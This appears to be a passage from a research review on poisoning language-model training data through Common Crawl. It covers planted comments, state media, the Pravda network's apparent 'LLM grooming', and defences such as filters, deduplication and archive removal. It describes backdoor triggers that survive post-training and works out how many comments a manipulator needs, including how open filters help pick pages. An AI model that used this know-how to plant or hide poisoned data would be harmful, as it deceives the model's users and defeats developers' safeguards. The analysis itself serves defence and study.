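| 30 trillion | 300 million | 6 million | 150 million | 4.6 billion |

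To promote one company in a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, the manipulator would have to comment on about a third of the 71 million pages with comments in a monthly crawl. For 30 trillion tokens, they would have to try more than twice as many pages as a whole crawl contains. If changing a model's beliefs instead takes a fixed number of planted tokens, whatever the size of the corpus, the first row of the table applies to every corpus, and an automated campaign could post the 260,000 comments needed.

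The developer's choices could change these figures in either direction. Microsoft used each token of general web text only 0.55 times on average, which would nearly double the number of comments needed. FineWeb's developers deduplicated each crawl separately, which could reduce the number because the training data may then include dozens of copies of one long-lived comment. Longer texts would require fewer placements. About 430 blog posts of 1,200 tokens each contain as many tokens as the 10,400 comments, and that many posts would fit within the crawl limit for a single new domain.

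## State media and propaganda networks in the crawl

Governments publish a great deal of news and commentary on the web, and some of it ends up in the data developers use to train language models. It is fairly easy to find such text in a crawl, harder to show that it survived filtering, and much harder to show that it changed a model's output. Claims about propaganda in AI often rest on evidence for only one of these three points.

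A state broadcaster writes for people, and its articles enter the crawl the same way other news does. A network of automated sites that people can barely use may instead be aimed at search engines and language models. Ordinary state news isn't data poisoning, because it isn't intended to manipulate models, though it may affect a model just as much.

### State media in FineWeb

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) give the broadest count of state media pages in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They started with outlets listed in State Media Monitor, a database that rates government control of media companies. A language model suggested the outlets' web addresses, and the researchers checked them by hand. They then searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, its counterpart for other languages, and extracted every page whose domain matched one of the 1,183 addresses. After they dropped countries and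 languages with few pages, the resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, had 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

FineWeb's developers deduplicated each crawl separately, so the dataset contains many state media articles more than once. Without the repeats, there are 58 million of these articles. All of them passed FineWeb's filters, which shows that state media can get into a cleaned corpus. The researchers didn't count the state media pages the filters removed, so the share that gets through is unknown.

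"State media" here covers the BBC as well as Russia's RT, so Li and colleagues divided the outlets into independent and controlled ones. In English, the controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. But state media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of all English pages over the same period, so controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14 to about 0.18 percent of the total. They had been at roughly twice that level in early 2017. Their share of state media pages has risen sharply since late 2024, mostly because independent broadcasters have begun to block crawlers, as many newspapers do.

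The labels are also debatable. The researchers applied the database's 2025 ratings to every year. In 2025, the database moved the US government's foreign broadcasters, such as Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share rises from 33 to 82 percent.

### Scripted news in Chinese training text

A search by domain misses state text that other sites have copied. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for matching wording instead. They compared the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a cleaned corpus made from Common Crawl, with about 530,000 articles that Chinese newspapers had printed on instructions from the central government and nearly 200,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought".

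For each pair of documents, they measured the overlap in sequences of five words by cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ²)

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the number of times that sequence *i* occurs in each document. They counted a pair as a match if the value was at least 0.2. Two documents with 500 different sequences each reach this value if they share 100. To check the threshold, two research assistants read a sample of pairs with values between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86 percent of the pairs contained copied text, and the other 95 percent.

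The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese text. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matched documents came from a known government or news domain. This helps explain why Li and colleagues, who searched by domain, found that state media supplied only 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2.

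Most of the matches share passages with an article rather than reprinting it whole, and some of these passages are standard phrases that appear throughout Chinese official writing. The 1.64 percent therefore measures how far the state's wording has spread, not how many propaganda articles the corpus contains. It may be too low, because the two collections include only part of what the Chinese state writes or dictates.

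Waight and colleagues then tested whether commercial models had trained on such text. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles and gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. Some state wording therefore probably got through these companies' filters, though it could have come from their own crawlers rather than Common Crawl.

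### Training a model on state news

To test how such text affects a model, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, whose original training data contained little Chinese. They trained each version on up to 64,000 documents from one of three sources: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX. To save computation, they updated only a small set of added parameters. They then trained each version to follow instructions, using English examples, and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer of a model without the extra Chinese text.

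After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The other two sources also made answers more favourable, but less so. The researchers also asked models trained on 64,000 documents whether China was an autocracy. The model trained on scripted news answered no and called China a democracy, while the one trained on ordinary web pages answered that China was an autocracy.

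The experiment by Waight and colleagues is strong evidence that state news can change a model's answers. The change survived post-training, whereas in the brand experiment by Graf and colleagues, most of the planted preference disappeared during post-training in the larger models. But the extra training consisted entirely of state news, while only 1.64 percent of CulturaX's Chinese documents matched state text. Waight and colleagues point out that the articles also came at the end of pretraining, when new text tends to have the most influence. They present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism and don't claim that it reproduces how companies train their models.

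The 80 percent figure counts how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, so a slight change of tone on most questions could produce the same number as a complete reversal.

### The same question in two languages

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model with state media removed from its training data, but they can compare its answers in different languages. In the experiment with Llama 2, the scripted news had its strongest effect on questions in Chinese. The effect was weaker in Japanese and weaker still in Korean, both of which share some written characters, and therefore tokens, with Chinese. If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, they should give more favourable answers in Chinese than in English.

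Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, one to a question asked in Chinese and one to the same question in another language. Both answers were translated into the same language so that the assistants couldn't tell which was which. They chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, for other questions. When a language model judged answers to the questions about China, it chose the answer to the Chinese question 68.8 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 for GPT-3.5, 84.0 for GPT-4o and 88.2 for Claude Opus. Questions from real users produced the same pattern.

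State media is only one possible explanation. People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably for other reasons, and censorship removes critical pages that would otherwise have been in the crawl. The comparison can't separate the effect of state media from the effect of censorship.

Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison for 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, models were more likely to favour the government when answering in the national language. In countries with a free press, the language made little difference, or answers in the national language were slightly less favourable. The pattern didn't appear when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States or China, so the cause isn't simply that models are more polite in some languages. The finding is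 still a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways. The models were from 2024 or earlier, although the researchers say they have replicated the language comparisons with newer ones.

### Languages with little text

State media makes up a much larger share of the web in some smaller languages than in English. The first two columns of figures are from Li and colleagues, and multiplying them gives the third.

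| Language | State media as a share of all pages | Controlled outlets' share of state media | Controlled outlets as a share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

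Russian has far more state media pages than any of these languages, but it also has so much other text that they make up only 1.0 percent.

A high share doesn't always mean propaganda. In Norwegian Nynorsk and Scottish Gaelic, it comes from independent public broadcasters that publish in a language few others use. The Uyghur figure may include pages from critics of the Chinese government, because the controlled outlets in the 2025 ratings include Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster with a long-standing Uyghur service.

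Still, smaller languages are more exposed because each article makes up a larger share of the available text, as the figures for Oromo from Carlini and colleagues showed. A state outlet's article may also be the only detailed account of a local event in that language, since few foreign newspapers publish in it. State outlets' articles are often free to read, while many commercial newspapers use paywalls.

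A manipulator can easily exploit this weakness with translation software. MinHash doesn't match an article with its translation, so a developer can end up with the same story in 30 languages. English text offers some protection because a model can apply what it learns in one language to another, but the cross-country comparison suggests that this protection is incomplete.

Li and colleagues also studied how state media affects answers, but only through retrieval. They gave four older models, including GPT-4o, articles from WorldStateMedia and asked which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. One setup imitated a language in which one state's media dominates by pairing questions in Russian with articles from Russian outlets, questions in Ukrainian with articles from Ukrainian outlets, and so on. The models' answers then differed more between languages, especially when the articles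 were ones the outlets publish in English for foreigners. The answers were more consistent when the models received articles from all the countries claiming a territory.

The researchers report that state media made the answers less factual in 8 of 16 tests and more factual in 2, whereas Wikipedia articles made them more factual in 7 of 8. But they defined a factual answer as one that agrees with Wikipedia, which gives Wikipedia an advantage. They also didn't train a model on WorldStateMedia, so the tests don't show what models would learn from such articles in pretraining.

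### The Pravda network and its purpose

The Pravda network may publish with the aim of reaching language models, whereas the publishing of the state outlets discussed so far can be explained without that aim. VIGINUM, a French government service that monitors foreign disinformation, described the network in February 2024. The network's sites copy articles from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels, translate them automatically and publish them under names that suggest local news.

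The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) suggests that the network's purpose may be "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with text so that language models absorb it. The project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, counted 97 sites at 182 domains and subdomains. It estimated that they published more than 3.6 million articles a year.

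This well-known number comes from a small sample. The researchers chose ten sites at random, counted their articles over 48 hours, and found an average of 213.4 per site. They scaled this up to the whole network over a year. One site, aimed at Serbian speakers, supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample. Without it, the same method gives about 2 million articles a year. The site for the United States, which wasn't in the sample, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. Adding it to the original ten would raise the estimate to about 9 million.

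The American Sunlight Project considers its figure an underestimate for this reason. Others have reported the figure as a count for a particular year. Gizmodo's *Russia Is Grooming Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*, for example, says that the network produced 3.6 million articles "in 2024 alone", although the figure is based on a sample from January and February 2025. The website Pulse Z cites a different estimate from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue of about 6,000 articles a day in 2024, or about 2.2 million for the year.

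The evidence that the network is meant to influence language models comes largely from how its sites work. They have no search function, are badly formatted and don't scroll properly, so people don't seem to be the main audience. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, adds that the English site's robots.txt file and sitemap make it easy for crawlers to collect its articles, and considers the intent to influence models almost certain.

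But website owners normally publish sitemaps to attract search engines, and a propagandist who wanted to fill search results would build much the same sites. The American Sunlight Project itself lists two other explanations, that the network may be trying to saturate the web with its message or to make claims seem true by repeating them in many places. The project dates the network to early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, so its operators may have started with another purpose and taken an interest in language models later.

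### What the chatbot tests measured

In March 2025, a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, put the network in the headlines. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report that ten leading chatbots, when asked about false claims the network had spread, repeated them 33 percent of the time. They write that the network is infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", which points to web search, but many readers took the result as proof that the network had got into the models' training data.

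Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its test prompts or its scoring rules. They also object that the test used obscure questions designed to get around the chatbots' safeguards, and that it counted some answers as repeating a claim when the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation.

In April 2025, researchers tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, all with web search. They asked each chatbot 13 questions in English, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. How often the chatbots cited these sites depended heavily on the question.

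| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims that the press has debunked | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's questions | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 |
| Detailed claims found only in pro-Kremlin sources | Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological laboratories in Armenia that develop weapons? | 160 | 20 |

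Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda sites because of data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable text. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites should have come up for all kinds of questions. Most of the answers that cited the sites also warned that the claims were unverified or came from disinformation campaigns, and only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. But about a third of the others treated the sites as one side in a set of conflicting reports.

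Data voids and grooming can occur together. Text meant to change a model should have the most effect where it has the least competing text, so a successful campaign might produce the same pattern. A manipulator could also look for data voids and fill them. Alyukov and colleagues consider this possibility but think it unlikely here, because the network copies whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish and doesn't concentrate on neglected subjects. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, attributes some chatbot failures to data voids and others to deliberate manipulation.

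Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never cited a Pravda site, which doesn't fit an explanation based on Pravda sites in search results. It may have found the claims on other websites, learned them in training or guessed, and the test results don't establish which. The researchers didn't turn off web search, so neither their results nor NewsGuard's show whether the network has affected what models learn in pretraining.

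### Searching the crawl for the network

Two searches have looked for the network's pages in Common Crawl. In the blog post *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi, a researcher who has worked on training data, searched for 306 domains and found almost 2 million documents in the 2024 crawls. He also found 880,000 in 2020, two years before the network began, so much of what he counted must be unrelated to it. The search may well have included two established newspapers, *Ukrainska Pravda* and Slovakia's *Pravda*, since about a third of the documents were in Ukrainian and another third in Slovak. In a footnote, Brandizzi classifies only 2.68 percent of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

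He then searched Nemotron, a filtered corpus from Nvidia, and found the domains in 30 of every million documents in its high-quality part and 2 of every million in its low-quality part. He thinks this suggests that filters are poor at detecting subtle propaganda. But if many of the pages are ordinary newspaper articles, the result would instead suggest that the filters work.

DFRLab provides better evidence because it searched for the network's English site by its exact domain, news-pravda.com. Common Crawl had 37 of the site's pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, so the network's text is certainly in the archive. But even if all 40,000 pages were in a single crawl, they would make up only about 0.002 percent of it. The site's sitemap also lists far more articles than CCBot has collected.

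Over twelve monthly crawls, 40,000 pages is about 3,300 per crawl, more than three times the 2022 limit for the lowest-ranked domains, so the domain has probably risen in Common Crawl's ranking. Links from other sites, including Wikipedia, may have helped. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia editors have repeatedly cited the network's articles. The network's claims can also enter training data through the Wikipedia articles that cite them.

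The network doesn't seem to have been designed around Common Crawl's rules, however. In 2024 it moved its country sites from separate domains to subdomains of news-pravda.com. Common Crawl applies one page budget to a domain and all its subdomains, so dozens of sites now share a budget instead of each having its own.

DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, had learned from propaganda. The researchers gave a version without post-training the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it could write the rest.

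| Text | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| RT article with false claims about US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Completed almost word for word |
| Articles from Reliable Russian News, a site of Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
| Articles on sites of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms that spread state media | Pages without the article text | Not reproduced |
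| Press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN | Text present in the page | Completed almost word for word |
| The English Pravda site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Not testable |

CCBot couldn't collect the Glassbridge articles because the sites load them with JavaScript, which it doesn't run. The press release was in the HTML, so CCBot could collect it. Outlets often reprint press releases, so the model may have learned it from several sites. The model may have learned the RT article from several sites too.

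The missing Doppelgänger articles don't prove that Meta filtered them out, because models memorise only a small part of their training data, mostly text that occurs many times. An article can also influence a model that can't reproduce it. A model that can complete RT's article was almost certainly trained on it, but may still reject the article's claim when a user asks about laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab did not test how models answer such questions.

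It nevertheless says the Pravda articles will "almost certainly" skew future models, and cites the 250-document experiment. But that experiment planted a backdoor, whereas the network's articles compete with all other reporting on the war in Ukraine. They are more likely to influence a model on a minor claim that no newspaper has examined, or in a language with few newspapers. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so a direct test would need a newer open model of similar size.

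## Defences and what they cost

Website owners, Common Crawl and developers can each remove planted text before a model learns from it, but researchers have tested few methods for doing so. Graf and colleagues, who studied planted comments, proposed defences for websites and developers but tested none of them. Most defences also remove some legitimate text or take up somebody's time, and the people who lose text or time are often not the ones who benefit.

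### At the website

A site can require an account before anyone comments, limit how fast a visitor can post, and delete suspicious comments. Requiring accounts would make the most difference on WordPress sites. In the sample that Graf and colleagues broke down by comment software, about 79 percent of the pages that took comments without an account used WordPress. If every WordPress site required an account, a manipulator without accounts would have to try about 3.9 million pages instead of 820,000 to get 250 comments into the corpus. But many sites let anyone register, and a program can register too.

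A rate limit stops a program that posts hundreds of comments on one site in an hour. But a manipulator who needs 6,300 comments can post one on each of 6,300 sites, and nothing would look unusual on any one site. A company that handles comments for many sites could see the pattern. Graf and colleagues suggest tools that flag repetitive or anomalous comments. These would work best at such a company, though a manipulator can use a language model to word each comment differently.

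Human moderators may catch what these tools miss, as Wikipedia's editors often do within minutes, but an old blog may have nobody checking its comments. Stricter rules also discourage honest readers from commenting. Site owners have their own reasons to fight spam, but they gain nothing from protecting an AI company's training data, and many would rather block its crawler. To test these defences properly, researchers would have to post on live sites, which Graf and colleagues avoided.

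### Withdrawing a page from the archive

If someone discovers a planted page after CCBot has captured it, Common Crawl would have to remove it from files it has already published. The best evidence on whether it can comes from a copyright dispute with news publishers. In November 2025, Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that the archive still held articles publishers had asked Common Crawl to remove. He found millions of articles from publications such as *The Economist* and *The Wall Street Journal*, according to PPC Land. Common Crawl had agreed to remove *The New York Times*' articles and had confirmed a similar request from the Danish Rights Alliance, but Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, notes that *The Atlantic* found articles from both still available.

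Common Crawl's executive director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). He denies lying to publishers and writes that nobody can edit WARC files after publication "without breaking their integrity". Instead, Common Crawl leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools and indexes.

Common Crawl describes its WARC files as "append-only and immutable once written", but this is a rule it has chosen to follow. *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), a letter to Skrenta from the publishers' group News Media Alliance, quotes terms of use that let Common Crawl remove content "at any time and for any reason". To remove a page, Common Crawl could replace the file with a copy that lacks it and then correct the index.

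The work this takes depends on how many pages have to go. A crawl has 100,000 WARC files, and the software shuffles the captures among them. If a site has *n* captures in the crawl, the expected share of files that contain at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

To remove a newspaper with 100,000 captures from a crawl like that of August 2026, Common Crawl would have to rewrite 63 percent of the WARC files, or about 54 of 85 tebibytes. It would then have to do the same for dozens of older crawls. Withdrawing a small amount of poison would be much easier than the removals the publishers want. For 250 planted pages, Common Crawl would have to rewrite at most 250 files, or about 0.2 tebibytes.

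The publishers' complaints also suggest that cost is the obstacle to deletion. In June 2026, lawyers for Digital Content Next, a trade group of US publishers, sent a letter demanding that Common Crawl stop collecting members' protected articles and delete those it had. They said Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed that it was complying with such requests, then explained after long delays that it could not because of the cost of solving technical problems. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter. Some members of the News Media Alliance say they sent requests more than two and a half years ago without result. These accounts come from one side of a legal dispute, and Common Crawl may have deleted some articles since *The Atlantic*'s report.

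Hiding an address from the index is a poor remedy for planted text. Developers who process whole files don't need the index, so the page would stay in their training data. It would also be harder to trace, because an investigator who looked up the address would find no captures.

Manipulators could also abuse the kind of fast removal procedure the News Media Alliance wants. Someone who bought a defunct newspaper's domain could pose as the publisher and ask Common Crawl to delete old articles that contradict a planted claim. To prevent this, staff would have to check who owned the domain when CCBot captured the articles.

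### Copies already downloaded

Deleting a page from Common Crawl's archive does not remove it from copies that developers have already downloaded, or from corpora such as C4 and FineWeb, which other organisations distribute. It also does not change models already trained on it. A recall would work only if developers learned which pages to delete and deleted them before their next training run.

Common Crawl already runs something similar for copyright. In September 2025 it published a registry of sites whose owners had sent it legal requests to opt out. Common Crawl (2025) explained that many users of its data didn't know about these requests. By June 2026, a single entry from the News Media Alliance covered more than 900 news sites. Skrenta (2026) writes in *Q2 2026 Update* that Common Crawl is still refining the registry.

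The News Media Alliance complains that the registry is one of 27 items at the bottom of Common Crawl's homepage, and that nothing there tells users to leave out the listed sites. A recall list for planted text would need a clear instruction to leave out the listed pages, along with their exact addresses and capture dates, since a site may have carried the text for only a month. A developer could apply such a list only to a corpus that records where each document came from.

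If Common Crawl meets the publishers' demands and deletes the articles of hundreds of newspapers from past crawls, future corpora will contain less of the reliable reporting that contradicts false claims.

### Comments and repeated text

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could remove comments when they extract a page's text. If the software recognises a share *d* of the planted comments, then a manipulator who wants *n* of them in the corpus has to try

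*n* / (*p* × (1 − *d*))

pages, where *p* is the inclusion probability without this defence. For 250 comments, the number rises from 190,000 to 1.9 million if the software finds 90 percent of them, and to 19 million if it finds 99 percent. This would do nothing against a manipulator's own site or a false edit on Wikipedia.

Only 3.4 percent of pages have comments, so a developer who removed them would lose little text from ordinary sites. But forums consist almost entirely of user posts, and popular Reddit posts even served as examples of good text for DCLM-Baseline. A developer could keep user posts and filter them separately, as Graf and colleagues also propose, but the usual quality classifiers don't measure whether a fluent comment is true.

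A stricter search for duplicates could catch a comment that someone pasted under many articles. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the Latvian company Tilde, whose developers searched for duplicates with a program called Onion. It marks a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences have appeared in text it has already processed. Lightly reworded comments are less likely to get past Onion than past MinHash, because each new variant can share sequences with many earlier ones. A comment written from scratch would still pass. The developers also couldn't run Onion on their English text because there was too much of it.

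### The origin and history of a page

A developer can give less weight to pages where planted text is more likely. Graf and colleagues suggest doing this for pages that accept comments without an account. By their figures, these make up about 0.8 percent of the crawl, so the developer would lose little training data. If a developer used them a tenth as often as other pages, a manipulator would need ten times as many comments there for the same effect. A manipulator who registered accounts could avoid the penalty by posting on pages that require one.

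Developers could also favour older or better-connected sites, which would make new domains less useful to a manipulator. But this would penalise legitimate new sites too, and link rank is a poor guide to quality.

Graf and colleagues also propose comparing captures of the same page from different crawls and flagging those where new user-submitted text has appeared. A single new comment is weak evidence of manipulation, but it would be stronger evidence if a hundred old articles all gained a comment about the same kettle in one month. The method could also reveal a false sentence added to an old article, or a domain whose text changed completely after a sale. It can't help with a page that has no earlier capture, and about a third of the addresses in the August 2026 crawl were new to the crawler.

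### Agreement between independent sites

A developer could keep a claim only if several independent sites make it. This would remove the invented kettle prize if only the manufacturer mentioned it. It would also remove many true statements, especially in languages with few websites. A local newspaper may be the only source for a council decision, and a scientific result often appears first in a single paper.

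It is also hard to tell whether sites are independent. The Pravda network's sites copy from the same sources, and many ordinary Chinese-language sites repeat passages from state-scripted news. A program that counted how many domains made a claim would treat claims from either group as widely confirmed. None of the published pipelines described earlier checks whether independent sites confirm a claim. To do that, a developer would have to identify the claims in billions of pages and trace who had copied from whom.

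### TildeOpen's filter for Russian propaganda

Excluding whole sources or subjects is simpler. Tilde did this for TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model that covers 34 European languages. To keep out Russian state propaganda, the developers removed pages from blacklisted domains. The blacklists target sites that EU countries have banned for spreading propaganda or false information. Bergmanis and colleagues attribute the bans to Latvia's media regulator, among others.

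In the remaining Russian text, they still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material. They then sorted the Russian documents by subject with latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that looks for words that tend to occur in the same documents. It treats each document as a mixture of topics:

*p*(*w* | *d*) = Σ *p*(*w* | *k*) × *p*(*k* | *d*), summed over all topics *k*

where *p*(*w* | *d*) is the probability of word *w* in document *d*, *p*(*w* | *k*) is its probability in topic *k*, and *p*(*k* | *d*) is the share of topic *k* in the document. The developers divided the text into 200 clusters this way and removed those with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects.

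Filtering removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents. The corpus contains 77.5 billion Russian tokens. If that count was taken after filtering, and the removed documents were of average length, the developers discarded about 4 billion Russian tokens, more than the 3.6 billion tokens they had in Macedonian.

A subject filter can catch propaganda that other sites have copied, which a blacklist of known outlets would miss. But the developers applied it only to Russian text. The Pravda network translates its articles automatically, and only the blacklists and ordinary filters would check a Bulgarian or Latvian version. Even in Russian, the subject filter could miss propaganda in an article about sport or food prices.

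The filter also removes honest text on the same subjects. Latent Dirichlet allocation ignores word order, and opponents of a war use many of the same words as its supporters. The filter can therefore remove independent Russian-language reporting on Ukraine, ordinary history and writing by LGBT people along with the propaganda. The model is then trained on less Russian text that contradicts any propaganda the filter missed.

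Tilde tested the pretrained model on grammar, reading comprehension and exam knowledge, and human reviewers counted its language errors. These tests can't show whether the filter made the model less likely to repeat propaganda. To measure that, Tilde would have to train one model with the filter and one without it, and ask both about the war.

Deciding what to exclude is also a political judgement. A company in Moscow could use the same method, with a list from its own government, to remove Western reporting. Such lists change, as when State Media Monitor reclassified Voice of America as state-controlled. Excluding everything about LGBT subjects is especially hard to defend as a measure against propaganda, because it removes both sides' arguments.

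Even an unfiltered corpus may favour governments that control their press, because many independent news sites block crawlers while state-controlled outlets allow them. Blacklisting specific outlets is easier to justify than banning subjects, because outsiders can examine each entry and the corpus can still include other views on the same events.

### Further training and tests for backdoors

Post-training works best when it covers the subject of the planted text. In the brand experiment, it removed most of the largest model's planted preference. A developer who knows about a false claim can also add correct answers on that subject. Post-training is less reliable against a backdoor, because its clean examples don't contain the trigger. In the agent experiment, the file path backdoor still worked in the largest model after all post-training.

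Finding a backdoor by testing the model is difficult without knowing the trigger. One trigger that Graf and colleagues used had four letters, so a developer could try all 456,976 combinations. Ten letters give about 141 trillion combinations, which would take four and a half years to try at a million prompts per second.

Even the right trigger may not work on the first try. In the agent experiment, the rare string produced the command in only 1.8 percent of single attempts. At that rate, a tester would need about 165 prompts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the command once. Trying every four-letter combination 165 times each would take about 75 million prompts. The tester also has to recognise the planted behaviour, which is easy with gibberish but much harder with a slightly biased recommendation.

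Developers can also search their training text for poison. A program should be able to find a random string that appears in 250 unrelated documents and is always followed by gibberish. But product codes and rare surnames also appear in a few hundred documents, and poisoned text written in fluent prose contains no gibberish. Kumar and colleagues examined a model's internal computations instead, but their measurement only distinguished refusals from answers.

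If a developer finds poisoned data after training, the surest remedy is to delete it from the corpus and retrain the model from scratch. This is extremely expensive for a large model, so the developer would probably try training the existing model further first.

### Open and secret pipelines

Manipulators can test their text against filters that developers have published, and reword it to get through. In the tests by Graf and colleagues, rewording comments this way did not significantly increase how many survived.

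Choosing pages could help far more. With the published filters, a manipulator can find out which pages in the archive would have passed them and comment only on those. Most of the losses in filtering would then disappear, leaving mainly those in text extraction:

250 / 0.719 ≈ 350 comments

A manipulator who knows only which pages accept comments needs about 6,300. The lower figure assumes that moderators leave the comments up, CCBot captures the pages again, and the pages still pass the filters. Nobody has tested that figure on live sites, but it suggests that openness could make such a campaign considerably easier.

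Openness also lets outsiders find planted text. Researchers could trace a page from a crawler trap into FineWeb, and count state media articles there, because anyone can download the corpus. With a secret corpus, they can only test the finished model and try to infer what it was trained on. A developer may also have little reason to disclose a problem that nobody else can see.

Keeping a pipeline secret gives limited protection. Microsoft used several of the same tools as the makers of open corpora, so a manipulator who practises on an open pipeline learns something about a secret one. The results won't transfer perfectly, since even a different text extractor changes which pages are kept. A company could let independent auditors search its corpus while keeping its exact filters secret, but the public would then have to trust the auditors.

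### Who is responsible

Common Crawl wants the users of its data to take responsibility for it. In the UK's consultation on copyright and AI, it argued that whoever trains on the data should apply any opt-outs, not the organisation that archives the pages. Its terms of use, as quoted by the News Media Alliance, also require users to cover Common Crawl's losses from claims arising from AI systems trained on its data.

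A good argument for this division is that only the developer knows what a model is for. But many developers use corpora that others have filtered, and those filters often measure the wrong thing. The Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* criticises one common filter, which keeps pages that resemble those Reddit users upvoted, as inadequate for removing problematic content or bias.

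Microsoft says it removes domains full of machine-written text and scores text for factual accuracy. These checks might catch some planted text, but outsiders can't tell how much without a test on known examples. OpenAI's policy is to apply site owners' crawler instructions to public datasets, but this wouldn't stop manipulators, who would allow crawling.

Common Crawl already publishes quality and subject labels for pages in its archive. Without removing anything, it could also label pages with open comment forms, or domains whose text changed completely between crawls, and let each developer decide how to use the labels. This would take staff time at a small organisation, and how much of its money comes from AI companies is disputed. The News Media Alliance calculates that over 60 percent of donations in 2024 came from donors with direct or close ties to leading AI companies or data brokers,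 while Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, calls AI companies' donations a small fraction of what it needs to operate. Developers who depend on the archive would have good reason to pay for the labels, though manipulators could read them too.
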